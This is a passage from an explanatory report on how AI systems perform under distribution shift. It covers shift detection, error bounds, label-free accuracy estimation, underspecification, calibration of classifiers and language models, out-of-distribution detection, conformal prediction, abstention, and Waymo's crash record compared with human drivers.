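3. Compare the samples on each number separately. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes every possible value, finds the share of each sample that lies below it, and records the largest difference between the two shares. It then calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large (the p-value).
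4. Correct for the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, report a shift only if at least one p-value is below 0.5%.

The other approach is to train a second program, called a domain classifier, to tell old inputs from new ones. It is trained on half of each sample and tested on the other half. If the distributions are the same, it should do no better than chance. On 1,000 test inputs, half of them old, that would mean about 500 right answers, give or take 31, so a score of 560 would be strong evidence of a shift.

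Rabanser and colleagues tried these methods on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing examples of one category. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected:

| Method | 100 new pictures | 1,000 new pictures | 10,000 new pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-sample tests on the classifier's outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |
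| Two-sample tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the classifier's outputs worked best overall and requires no additional model. The domain classifier needed more data, but it can also identify the new inputs that differ most from the old ones, which helps people see what has changed.

Some of the shifts these methods detected were harmless. One experiment used photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides, with angles of 0 to 175 degrees in the old sample and 180 to 355 degrees in the new one. The tests flagged the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. Rabanser and colleagues also found a shift between MNIST's standard training and test sets, which people had assumed were split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but this made no practical difference.

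The formula for risk shows why detection and harm can come apart. With T for the test distribution, D for deployment and L for the loss, the change in risk is:

R(h, D) − R(h, T) = Σ [D(x, y) − T(x, y)] × L(h(x), y)

Each term multiplies a change in frequency by the loss on that kind of case. A shift detector measures only changes in frequency. If the system errs equally often on inputs that became more common and those that became rarer, the terms cancel and the risk stays the same, however large the shift.

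A small shift can do a lot of damage if it adds inputs on which the system nearly always fails, and small shifts are the hardest to detect. When Rabanser and colleagues altered only 10% of the new pictures, the best method detected the change 25% of the time with 100 pictures and 66% of the time with 10,000. In another test, where they altered pictures specifically to mislead the classifier, the same method detected the change 43% of the time with 100 pictures. Priye and colleagues' slow monitor from 2026 had a similar weakness.

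Comparing inputs cannot detect some harmful shifts. In a pure concept shift, like the tax change that made a chatbot's answer wrong, the questions stay the same, so the two samples match. Reducing each input to a few numbers can hide other shifts, because different inputs can produce the same numbers.

To find out whether a detected shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest getting correct labels for the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new. If the system does badly on those, the shift is probably harmful. Someone still has to supply the labels, but in their experiments this meant labeling 0.1% to 1% of the pictures.

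### Bounds on the error

The same formula gives a classical limit on the change in risk. If the loss is always between 0 and 1, this change cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

In the earlier example of easy and hard cases, the share of hard cases rose from 10% to 50%, so the distance is 0.4. The bound allows the error rate to change by up to 40 points, while the actual change was 7.6 points. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, point out that bounds of this type are uninformative unless the two distributions are close. The distance also depends on the correct answers as well as the inputs, so nobody can calculate it from unlabelled data.

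More recent theory separates shift from other causes of error. Sloman, Caprio and Kaski (2026), in *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift*, study systems that output probabilities. They define epistemic error, e, as the total variation distance between the system's predicted distribution and the true one in the place of use. Their bound has the form:

Pr(e ≥ α + B + C + D) ≤ δ

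Here B is the error from using a type of model that cannot fit the training data exactly, C is the error from having too little data, and D (in this formula only) is the distance between the training and target distributions. The user chooses the margin α, and δ is the resulting limit on the probability. More data of the same kind reduces C but not D. A hospital that adds records from distant hospitals may reduce C and increase D.

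Individual places differ from one another even without a systematic shift. Suppose a system has learned the average of all hospitals perfectly and is used at a new hospital drawn from the same population. Sloman and colleagues prove that the probability of an error of α or more is at most V/α², where V is the largest variance between hospitals in the probability of any event. If the standard deviation is at most 5 percentage points, V is at most 0.0025. The chance that the system is off by 10 points or more at the next hospital is then at most 25%, and the chance that it is off by 20 points or more is at most about 6%. More records per hospital would not lower these limits, because the system has already learned the average exactly.

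The bound is useful for deciding what to fix, but an assessor would need a value for D to certify a system with it. Sloman and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can be very loose.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other researchers have tried to estimate the accuracy on new data directly. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses the confidence that a classifier attaches to each answer:

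1. Run the classifier on labelled data from the old distribution that it did not see in training, and find its error rate.
2. Choose a confidence threshold so that the share of answers below it equals that error rate.
3. Run the classifier on the new, unlabelled data. The share of answers below the same threshold is the estimated error rate.

Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 1,000 old pictures wrong, and exactly 80 of its answers have a confidence below 0.62. If its confidence is below 0.62 on 1,500 of 10,000 new pictures, the estimated error rate is 15%. The method assumes only that the number of answers below 0.62 will continue to match the number of wrong answers, so the 80 least confident answers need not be the 80 wrong ones.

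Garg and colleagues compared the estimates with the true accuracy on many datasets, including two collections of text that they classified with DistilBERT, a small language model. The table shows the average size of the error in the estimate, in percentage points, for ATC and for a simpler method that takes the classifier's average confidence as its accuracy:

| New data | ATC | Average confidence |
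| --- | --- | --- |
| Re-collected or restyled ImageNet pictures | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 7.1 | 11.0 |
| Animals of familiar kinds (Living-17) | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| Animals of unfamiliar kinds (Living-17) | 11.4 | 26.1 |

ATC was the better method in every row, but its errors on unfamiliar kinds of animals were large. In this test a classifier might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognise others. ATC's estimate is therefore least reliable when the new data contain things that were absent from the old data, which is also where reweighting fails for lack of overlap. Garg and colleagues also analysed a simplified case in which the new inputs lie closer to the boundary between two categories. ATC overestimates accuracy in that case, which is the more dangerous error for a safety assessment.

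Miller and colleagues studied the regularity that Recht and colleagues had noticed between old and new accuracy. Recht and colleagues had offered a simple model of it. Each picture has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a classifier with skill s has an accuracy of Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It follows that:

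Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

The numbers u and v depend on the two sets of pictures but are the same for every classifier. All classifiers should therefore lie on one straight line when plotted on suitably stretched axes.

Miller and colleagues checked this with more than 3,000 trained models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between classifiers for ImageNet and its replica, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Training a model for longer or on more data of the same kind moved it along the same line.

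Drawing the line requires labelled data from the new distribution and the results of several classifiers on that data. The line can then predict how another classifier will do under that shift, but it cannot predict the effect of a shift that nobody has measured.

The pattern has exceptions. The Camelyon17 dataset contains images of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals, which stain and scan their slides differently. Classifiers with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals had accuracies ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also broke the pattern, with the line accounting for only 44% of the variation. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures themselves, the line accounted for 93%. Miller and colleagues can explain this difference in a simplified mathematical model, but they have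 no general rule for predicting which shifts will follow a line.

### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that these exceptions are unavoidable. Suppose an assessor knows the old distribution perfectly, including the right answers, and knows exactly how often each input occurs in the new one, but does not know the right answers to the new inputs. If the assumptions about the shift allow two sets of answers, some classifier will have different accuracies under the two sets, and the assessor cannot calculate from the available data which accuracy is correct. In general, estimating a classifier's accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

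Their example uses two overlapping bell curves, but the fever alarm from the first section illustrates the same point. In July, 5% of patients have flu. Of those with flu, 80% have a fever, as do 10% of the others, so 13.5% of all patients have a fever. Some months later, that share has risen to 31%, and nobody has tested for flu.

One explanation is a label shift, in which flu has spread to 30% of patients and its symptoms are the same as before. The alarm is then wrong for 13% of patients, counting both false alarms and missed cases. The other explanation is a covariate shift, in which more people have a fever, but a patient with a fever still has about a 30% chance of having flu because other infections have spread too. The alarm is then wrong for about 23% of patients. The old data and the new temperatures are identical in both cases, so a method that gives the right answer in one must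 give the wrong answer in the other.

The University of Michigan faced this kind of ambiguity when its sepsis alerts surged in 2020. An assessor can resolve it with outside knowledge, such as reports that flu is spreading, or by testing some patients. ATC and reweighting also rely on assumptions of this kind, whether stated or not.

### Fifty classifiers with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that there is uncertainty about the system itself as well as about the new data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices in training such as the starting values.

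The copies scored almost the same on the ordinary ImageNet test, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, most copies scored between about 15% and 24%. Copies that did slightly better on the ordinary test did not reliably do better on the pixelated pictures. A larger classifier trained on much more data was more accurate throughout, but its copies also diverged.

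D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Many different solutions fit the training data and pass the ordinary test, and nothing in the procedure selects the one that will work elsewhere. They illustrate it with a standard epidemic model, in which β is the transmission rate and d is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/d. A β of 0.5 with a d of 5 gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a d of 10. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but at the peak 23% of the population is infected in the first and 40% in the second.

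Underspecification differs from a fault in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict cancer in the training data, so any copy that did well on those data would be likely to use the marks. With underspecification, some copies may have a fault that others lack, so finding no fault in one copy is little evidence that the next has none.

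They found similar variation in medical systems. Ten copies of a program that detects diabetic eye disease differed more in accuracy on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Among copies of a program that classifies skin conditions, accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, although much of that variation could have been due to chance.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in language models. They trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and adapted each one 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 versions were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. They then measured how closely each version's associations between gender and occupation tracked the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions relied on stereotypes much more than others with nearly the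 same accuracy. Repeating this experiment on a current chatbot would require paying to train it several times.

For an assessor, the uncertainty is epistemic because the copy a company releases behaves in a definite way on blurred pictures or pictures from unfamiliar cameras, and someone could find out how by testing it on them. The score of 75.9% and its margin of error don't include that information.

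Training several copies of a classifier and reporting how much they differ would reveal some of this uncertainty, but agreement between copies is not evidence that they are right. On pictures with heavy motion blur, the 50 copies had an average accuracy of 10%, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points.

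## Whether a model's own confidence warns of a shift

Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer. If that probability fell along with accuracy whenever inputs became unfamiliar, users could detect a harmful shift from the classifier's output. For example, a classifier that gets 60% of blurred pictures right would report a confidence of about 60% on them, and users could discount its answers or pass the pictures to a person. This agreement between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. Developers can check it on the original test data, but that check does not show whether the classifier will stay calibrated after a shift.

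### Pictures damaged in 80 ways

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of methods for estimating confidence under shift. They trained networks on the original CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, then damaged the test pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each. A blurred dog is still a dog, so this is a covariate shift. Four of their seven methods illustrate the main approaches:

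- The plain network reports the probability it computes for its top answer.
- Temperature scaling adjusts that probability after training, using held-out data from the original distribution.
- Dropout runs one network many times, switches off a random part of it each time and averages the results.
- An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks (here ten) that differ in their random starting values.

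They measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose 600 answers have an average confidence of 95% and are right 90% of the time, while another 400 have an average confidence of 70% and are right 50% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20, or 11 percentage points.

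Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the damage increased, whatever the method. The table gives the median ECE over the 80 damaged versions of each test, and the level that the worst quarter of versions exceeded, in percentage points:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
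| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling worked well on the original pictures and under light damage, but its error rose steeply under heavier damage. The method divides the network's raw scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities, and developers choose the T that best fits the original data. With two categories and a difference of 4 between their raw scores, the confidence is 98%. A T of 2 lowers it to 88%, which is correct if such answers are right 88% of the time. If blurred pictures produce equally large differences but the answers are right only 60% of the time, T would have to be about 10. Developers could not discover this from any amount of data from the original distribution.

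Recalibrating on the wrong data can make calibration worse. Ovadia and colleagues also trained networks to predict clicks on online advertisements, then simulated shift by randomly replacing some of the recorded categories. The median expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.7 points for the plain network and 11.3 after recalibration by temperature scaling.

Ensembles did best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Size alone did not explain the gain, since doubling the width of a single network did not help under medium or heavy damage. In the advertising experiment, however, the ensembles' median ECE was 10.0 points, slightly worse than the plain network's. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the method with the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test performed best under heavy shift, so a developer choosing by accuracy on that test would have rejected it.

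The hardest task was identifying bacteria from their DNA. The networks learned ten classes of bacteria, and the test mixed in 60 others. Even with the best method, answers with a confidence of 90% or more were right less than 65% of the time.

### What disagreement in an ensemble can reveal

An ensemble uses the kind of differences that D'Amour and colleagues found between their 50 classifiers. If its members give different predictions for an input, the training data probably did not determine the answer.

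Suppose ten networks each give a 50% chance that a picture shows a cat. The picture is probably ambiguous, and more training data of the same kind may not help. If five networks instead say 99% and five say 1%, the average is again 50%, but now the uncertainty comes from the choice of network. A standard formula separates the two cases:

Epistemic uncertainty = H(average of the members' probabilities) − average of H(each member's probabilities)

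H is entropy, which for two possible answers ranges from 0 bits for certainty to 1 bit for even odds. The result is 1 − 1 = 0 bits in the first case and 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits, close to the maximum, in the second.

This estimate can fail badly far from the training data because the members, despite their different random starting values, learned from the same examples, usually with the same design. If ten researchers each fit a straight line to the heights of children aged 5 to 12, using different samples, all ten will predict that a 40-year-old is about three metres tall. Their close agreement would not reveal the error, and neither would adding an eleventh researcher who used the same method.

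In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found something similar in satellite images. They tested 16 encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) by training small classifiers on their outputs. Then they added simulated cloud, motion blur and sensor noise to the images. Encoders built for satellite and aerial images were as well calibrated as general-purpose ones on clear images. Under medium cloud, their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 40.0 points, against 24.1 for the general-purpose group. Temperature scaling did not reduce the 40.0-point error, which was 40.3 afterwards.

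Ensembles helped only in part. All the members shared one encoder, so their disagreement could not reflect information the encoder had lost. For one encoder, the ensemble lowered the expected calibration error by 2.6 points under medium cloud but raised it by 2.7 under the heaviest. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders' outputs change too little when cloud covers the ground, so the classifier receives much the same input and its confidence stays high. Their evidence is correlational, and the satellite encoders also differ from the other group in size and design.

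### Confidence stated by language models

A chatbot can state its confidence as a number, which makes calibration easy to test. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of their answers were right.

The gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy depended on the difficulty of the question. In one set of questions, the models had to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then state the chance that the guess was close enough. Official life tables supplied the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models were overconfident, with an average confidence of 34.2% against a true probability of 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they were underconfident, at 80.5%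 against 92.0%. A model can therefore look well calibrated on a test that mixes easy and hard questions, then become overconfident when users ask harder ones, even if its behaviour on each question stays the same.

Larger models tend to do better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores (the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better) of 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.367 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But some of the strongest systems are still overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time, with little difference between questions with clear evidence and questions with buried evidence. Anthropic's model was close to calibrated when the evidence was clear and mildly overconfident when it was buried. Across models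 from six laboratories, 72% of wrong answers came with a confidence of 80% or more.

Unsolved mathematics is an extreme case of distribution shift, since the training data can't contain the solutions. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of settling each one. On the 87 that proved to be well posed and still open, its average estimate was 62%, but it settled nine (10%). Some of the gap comes from selection, because the model kept only problems it rated at 50% or higher, which favours estimates that are too high by chance. Its estimates were still useful for ranking the problems. It settled 4 of the 17 it rated at 75% or more (24%), against 5 of the other 70 (7%).

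Ordinary training for reasoning gives a model no reason to express doubt, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward to:

Reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². For example, when p is 0.6, stating 60% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.2. Since p² rises with p, the model still gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

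They trained a small model with seven billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several passages, then tested it on six unfamiliar sets of questions. The table gives the ECE in percentage points:

| Training | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the base model | 53 | 40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 37 | 46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 3 | 21 |

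The new reward gave better calibration on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, but a developer who saw only the error of 3 on familiar questions would have badly underestimated the error on unfamiliar ones. Ordinary training improved calibration on familiar questions but worsened it on unfamiliar ones. As with the conjectures, the ranking of answers by confidence held up better than the confidence values themselves. The chance that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one was 69% on familiar questions and 68% on unfamiliar ones. *CALIBER* (2026), a later method with a similar aim, also improved calibration on new kinds of question but did not fully correct it.

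Instead of relying on a model's stated confidence, researchers have also trained probes, small programs that predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on one set of questions about common misconceptions had an AUC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other sets, where 0.5 is guessing. They did worse than guessing on a fourth set, but probes retrained on that set reached 0.99, so the model's activity did contain the information, in a different form from the one the original probes had learned. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes worked reasonably well on new questions in the same field, but not consistently in other fields.

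### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an input differs from those the system was trained on, not whether the system's answer is right. A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The score may be the classifier's confidence or the distance from the input to the most similar training example. Each threshold gives two error rates, the share of unusual inputs that the detector misses and the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. Moving the threshold lowers one and raises the other.

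When unusual inputs are rare, most alarms can be false even if both error rates are low. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unusual inputs and flags 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 inputs:

| Unusual inputs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 98% |

If 1% of inputs are unusual, the detector can flag at most 0.9% of ordinary inputs for half its alarms to be correct. A buyer therefore can't work out from the error rates alone what share of alarms will be correct, because that also depends on how often unusual inputs occur, which is usually unknown.

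The error rates vary with the kind of shift. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) tests six detectors on five collections of images. Each detector's score is the average of its success rates on ordinary and unusual images, so guessing would score 50%. The detector based on the classifier's confidence scored 90% on one collection and 52% on another. A detector based on a separate model of the images scored 52% on the first collection but reached 89% elsewhere.

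### Detectors in a safety argument

Engineers in fields such as aviation write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews where out-of-distribution detectors can support such an argument. Before training, developers should set a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, because a requirement for "a robust detector" is too vague to check. Detectors can then expose gaps in the training data and parts of the intended conditions that the model has not learned. In use, an alarm can alert a person, switch the system to a safer mode or prompt engineers to retrain the model and revise the safety case.

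Hodge and colleagues warn against equating unusual inputs with unsafe ones. A system may handle an unusual input well, as the classifiers did with objects photographed from new angles, and may fail on an ordinary-looking one because of a gap in its training. A detector's accuracy therefore does not measure the system's safety, which depends on what happens after a correct alarm, a false alarm or a miss. They also judge ensembles and dropout inadequate for most safety-critical uses while a system is running, though they can help in testing before release.

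Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues use alarms to keep a running estimate of accuracy, without labels for the new inputs:

1. On labelled data, measure the detector's catch rate c, its false-alarm rate f, and the model's accuracy on ordinary and on shifted inputs.
2. In use, record the share t of recent inputs that the detector flags.
3. Estimate the true share of shifted inputs as s = (t − f) / (c − f).
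4. Average the two accuracies, giving the shifted one a weight of s.

One of their models identified animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. It was right 91% of the time on familiar cameras and 31% on unfamiliar ones. If the detector from the example above, with a c of 90% and an f of 5%, flags 22% of recent pictures, then s is 0.17 / 0.85, or 20%, and the model's estimated accuracy is 0.8 × 91% + 0.2 × 31%, or 79%.

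In simulated deployments, the estimates were typically within 1 to 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. They were much better than the original test result when shifted inputs were common, but usually no better when shifted inputs were rare. A weak detector also magnifies errors. If c is 60% and f is 40%, an error of 2 points in t becomes an error of 10 points in s.

The larger difficulty is step 1, which needs labelled examples of shifted inputs before the shift has happened. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also trained a model to outline polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It succeeded on 87% of images like those it was trained on, and on 71%, 74% and 33% of images in three other collections. An assessor who had only the first two of those other collections would have greatly overestimated the model's success rate on the third.

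### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer and its confidence with a set of answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005). The commonest version has four steps:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that the model did not see in training.
2. Give each case a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer.
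3. Choose a permitted miss rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new case, output every answer whose score would not exceed the threshold.

With 999 cases and a miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 900th-lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the output includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. The output might be "pneumonia" for a clear X-ray and "pneumonia, heart failure or neither" for an unclear one.

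The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the first 900. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model produces large sets.

A shift breaks exchangeability. The 90% is an average over all cases. If a tenth of the cases are hard, it could consist of 95% on easy cases and 45% on hard ones. When half are hard, the hit rate drops to 70%, and nothing in the output signals the drop. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states that its own distribution-free guarantee also fails when the data shift between calibration and test. Exchangeability can also fail when the model changes but the questions do not, which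 is the subject of *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026).

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published a correction for covariate shift in 2019. It weights each old case by D(x) / T(x), the same ratio of deployment frequency to test frequency used to correct an error rate. It then sets the threshold so that the weighted share of scores below it reaches 90%. The new case is also weighted, and its score is treated as infinitely bad because its true score is unknown.

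This last rule makes the method cautious when it has little relevant data. Suppose that only 4 of 1,000 old cases are hard, but half the new ones are. Each hard case has a weight of 125, and the old cases have a total weight of 1,000. A new hard case adds another 125, which is 11% of the new total of 1,125. Since that exceeds the permitted 10%, no threshold is high enough, and the method lists every possible answer. That output is useless for a diagnosis, but it accurately reflects how little data there is on hard cases.

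The correction requires the ratio for every input, and if that ratio is an estimate, the guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate. Like reweighting an error rate, the correction does not protect against a concept shift.

### Holding back and asking for help

Many researchers propose that a system should decline to answer, or call a person, when an input is unfamiliar. Withholding the least confident answers will raise the accuracy of the rest if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones, even if the confidence scores are not perfectly calibrated.

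In Lehmann and colleagues' satellite images, withholding the least confident 10% of answers raised accuracy on clear pictures, but the gain shrank to zero as the damage increased. For the most overconfident encoders, withholding those answers eventually lowered accuracy. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was 15%, yet confidence stayed high enough that a confidence-based rule would have let nearly every answer through.

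Language models have a different problem in that they rarely decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions that lack a definite answer, rest on a false premise or depend on outdated information. Larger models did little better than small ones, and training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average. Scoring probably explains part of this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Evaluators often use the same rule. For example, no model abstained in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, but abstaining could not have earned any points. There are signs that models can do better when the format allows it, since strong models in *ConfidenceBench* usually chose the confidence level for "I don't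 know" when the answer was unknowable.

Whether asking for help is worthwhile depends on what it costs. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues give an illustrative example for the polyp model, based loosely on American prices. An examination costs $635 if the model succeeds and $6,735 if it misses a polyp. Calling in a clinician brings the cost to about $1,925, allowing for the clinician's own mistakes. By these figures, calling the clinician is cheaper whenever the model's chance of failure exceeds about 21%. The model failed 13% of the time on familiar images, so it should work alone on those. It failed 26% to 67% of the time on the three other collections, so a clinician should take over there. The system can apply this rule only if it has some way to detect that the images have changed.

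In one simulation, using the model without a detector became more expensive than always calling a clinician once about 40% of the images came from a shifted source. With a detector that passed flagged images to a clinician, the model remained cheaper until that share reached about 90%. Improving the detector also saved more money than improving the model by the same amount. These savings depend on a clinician always being available, but a shift that affects a whole hospital can make every ward's system refer cases at once, much as Michigan's sepsis alerts surged in 2020.

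## Driverless cars outside familiar conditions

Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Because these miles come from actual use, they are good evidence about the streets where the cars already drive, but much weaker evidence about conditions that make up a tiny share of the total. In 2026 the main example was freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into lanes closed for construction.

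### The record on city streets

Waymo publishes its crash rates beside an estimate for human drivers over the same distance. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 estimated for human drivers. That is 183 crashes instead of about 1,024. With 183 crashes, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate is 0.58 to 0.78, so chance can't explain the difference.

The human crash rate is harder to establish than Waymo's. Waymo must tell the federal regulator about every crash with an alleged injury, whereas people fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. To estimate the human rate, Waymo starts with police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways and adds an allowance for unreported injuries. It then weights each part of a city by the miles its own cars drive there. This applies the reweighting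 method from the first section to the human drivers' results instead of the system's. It corrects for place but not for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages and crash rates are higher late at night.

The table gives injury crashes per million miles. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which treats crashes as independent events:

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's rate | 95% interval | Human rate |
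| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 0.42 to 0.74 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.87 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 0.66 to 1.12 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 0.26 to 0.93 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 0.33 to 1.67 | 6.44 |

The human crash rate varies more than threefold between cities, while Waymo's varies much less. The percentage reduction therefore depends heavily on the local human rate. It is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Predicting the reduction in a sixth city would require knowing how often people crash there.

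Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. This is strong evidence of a reduction even with so few crashes, but Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for one.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by motor insurers, read accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas.

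IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) breaks this down by city. Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco figure is far below Waymo's 90%. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, but the choice of human drivers for comparison may also matter. Teoh and colleagues used drivers from the whole urban area and did not adjust for where in it Waymo drove. If Waymo's miles were concentrated in the dense centre, where people crash more often, their method understates the cars' advantage.

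### Roads and weather missing from the record

Both comparisons cover surface streets only. Waymo's cars did not drive on freeways without a human driver during the years Teoh and colleagues studied, and Waymo says it still has too few freeway miles for a comparison. None of its five cities gets much snow.

The 82% figure probably would not apply to freeways even if the cars drove equally well there. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. That difference accounts for nearly half of the injury crashes avoided, and freeways have no cross traffic. The reduction was only 48% for rear-end crashes, which also happen on freeways.

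The cars have also changed, and Waymo pools miles from successive versions of its software and hardware because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, said in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that these changes make it hard to draw definitive conclusions from the mileage. Waymo replies that the pooled record measures its overall effect on road safety, and that it uses a separate internal process to decide whether each new version is safe enough to release.

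### Closed lanes on the freeway

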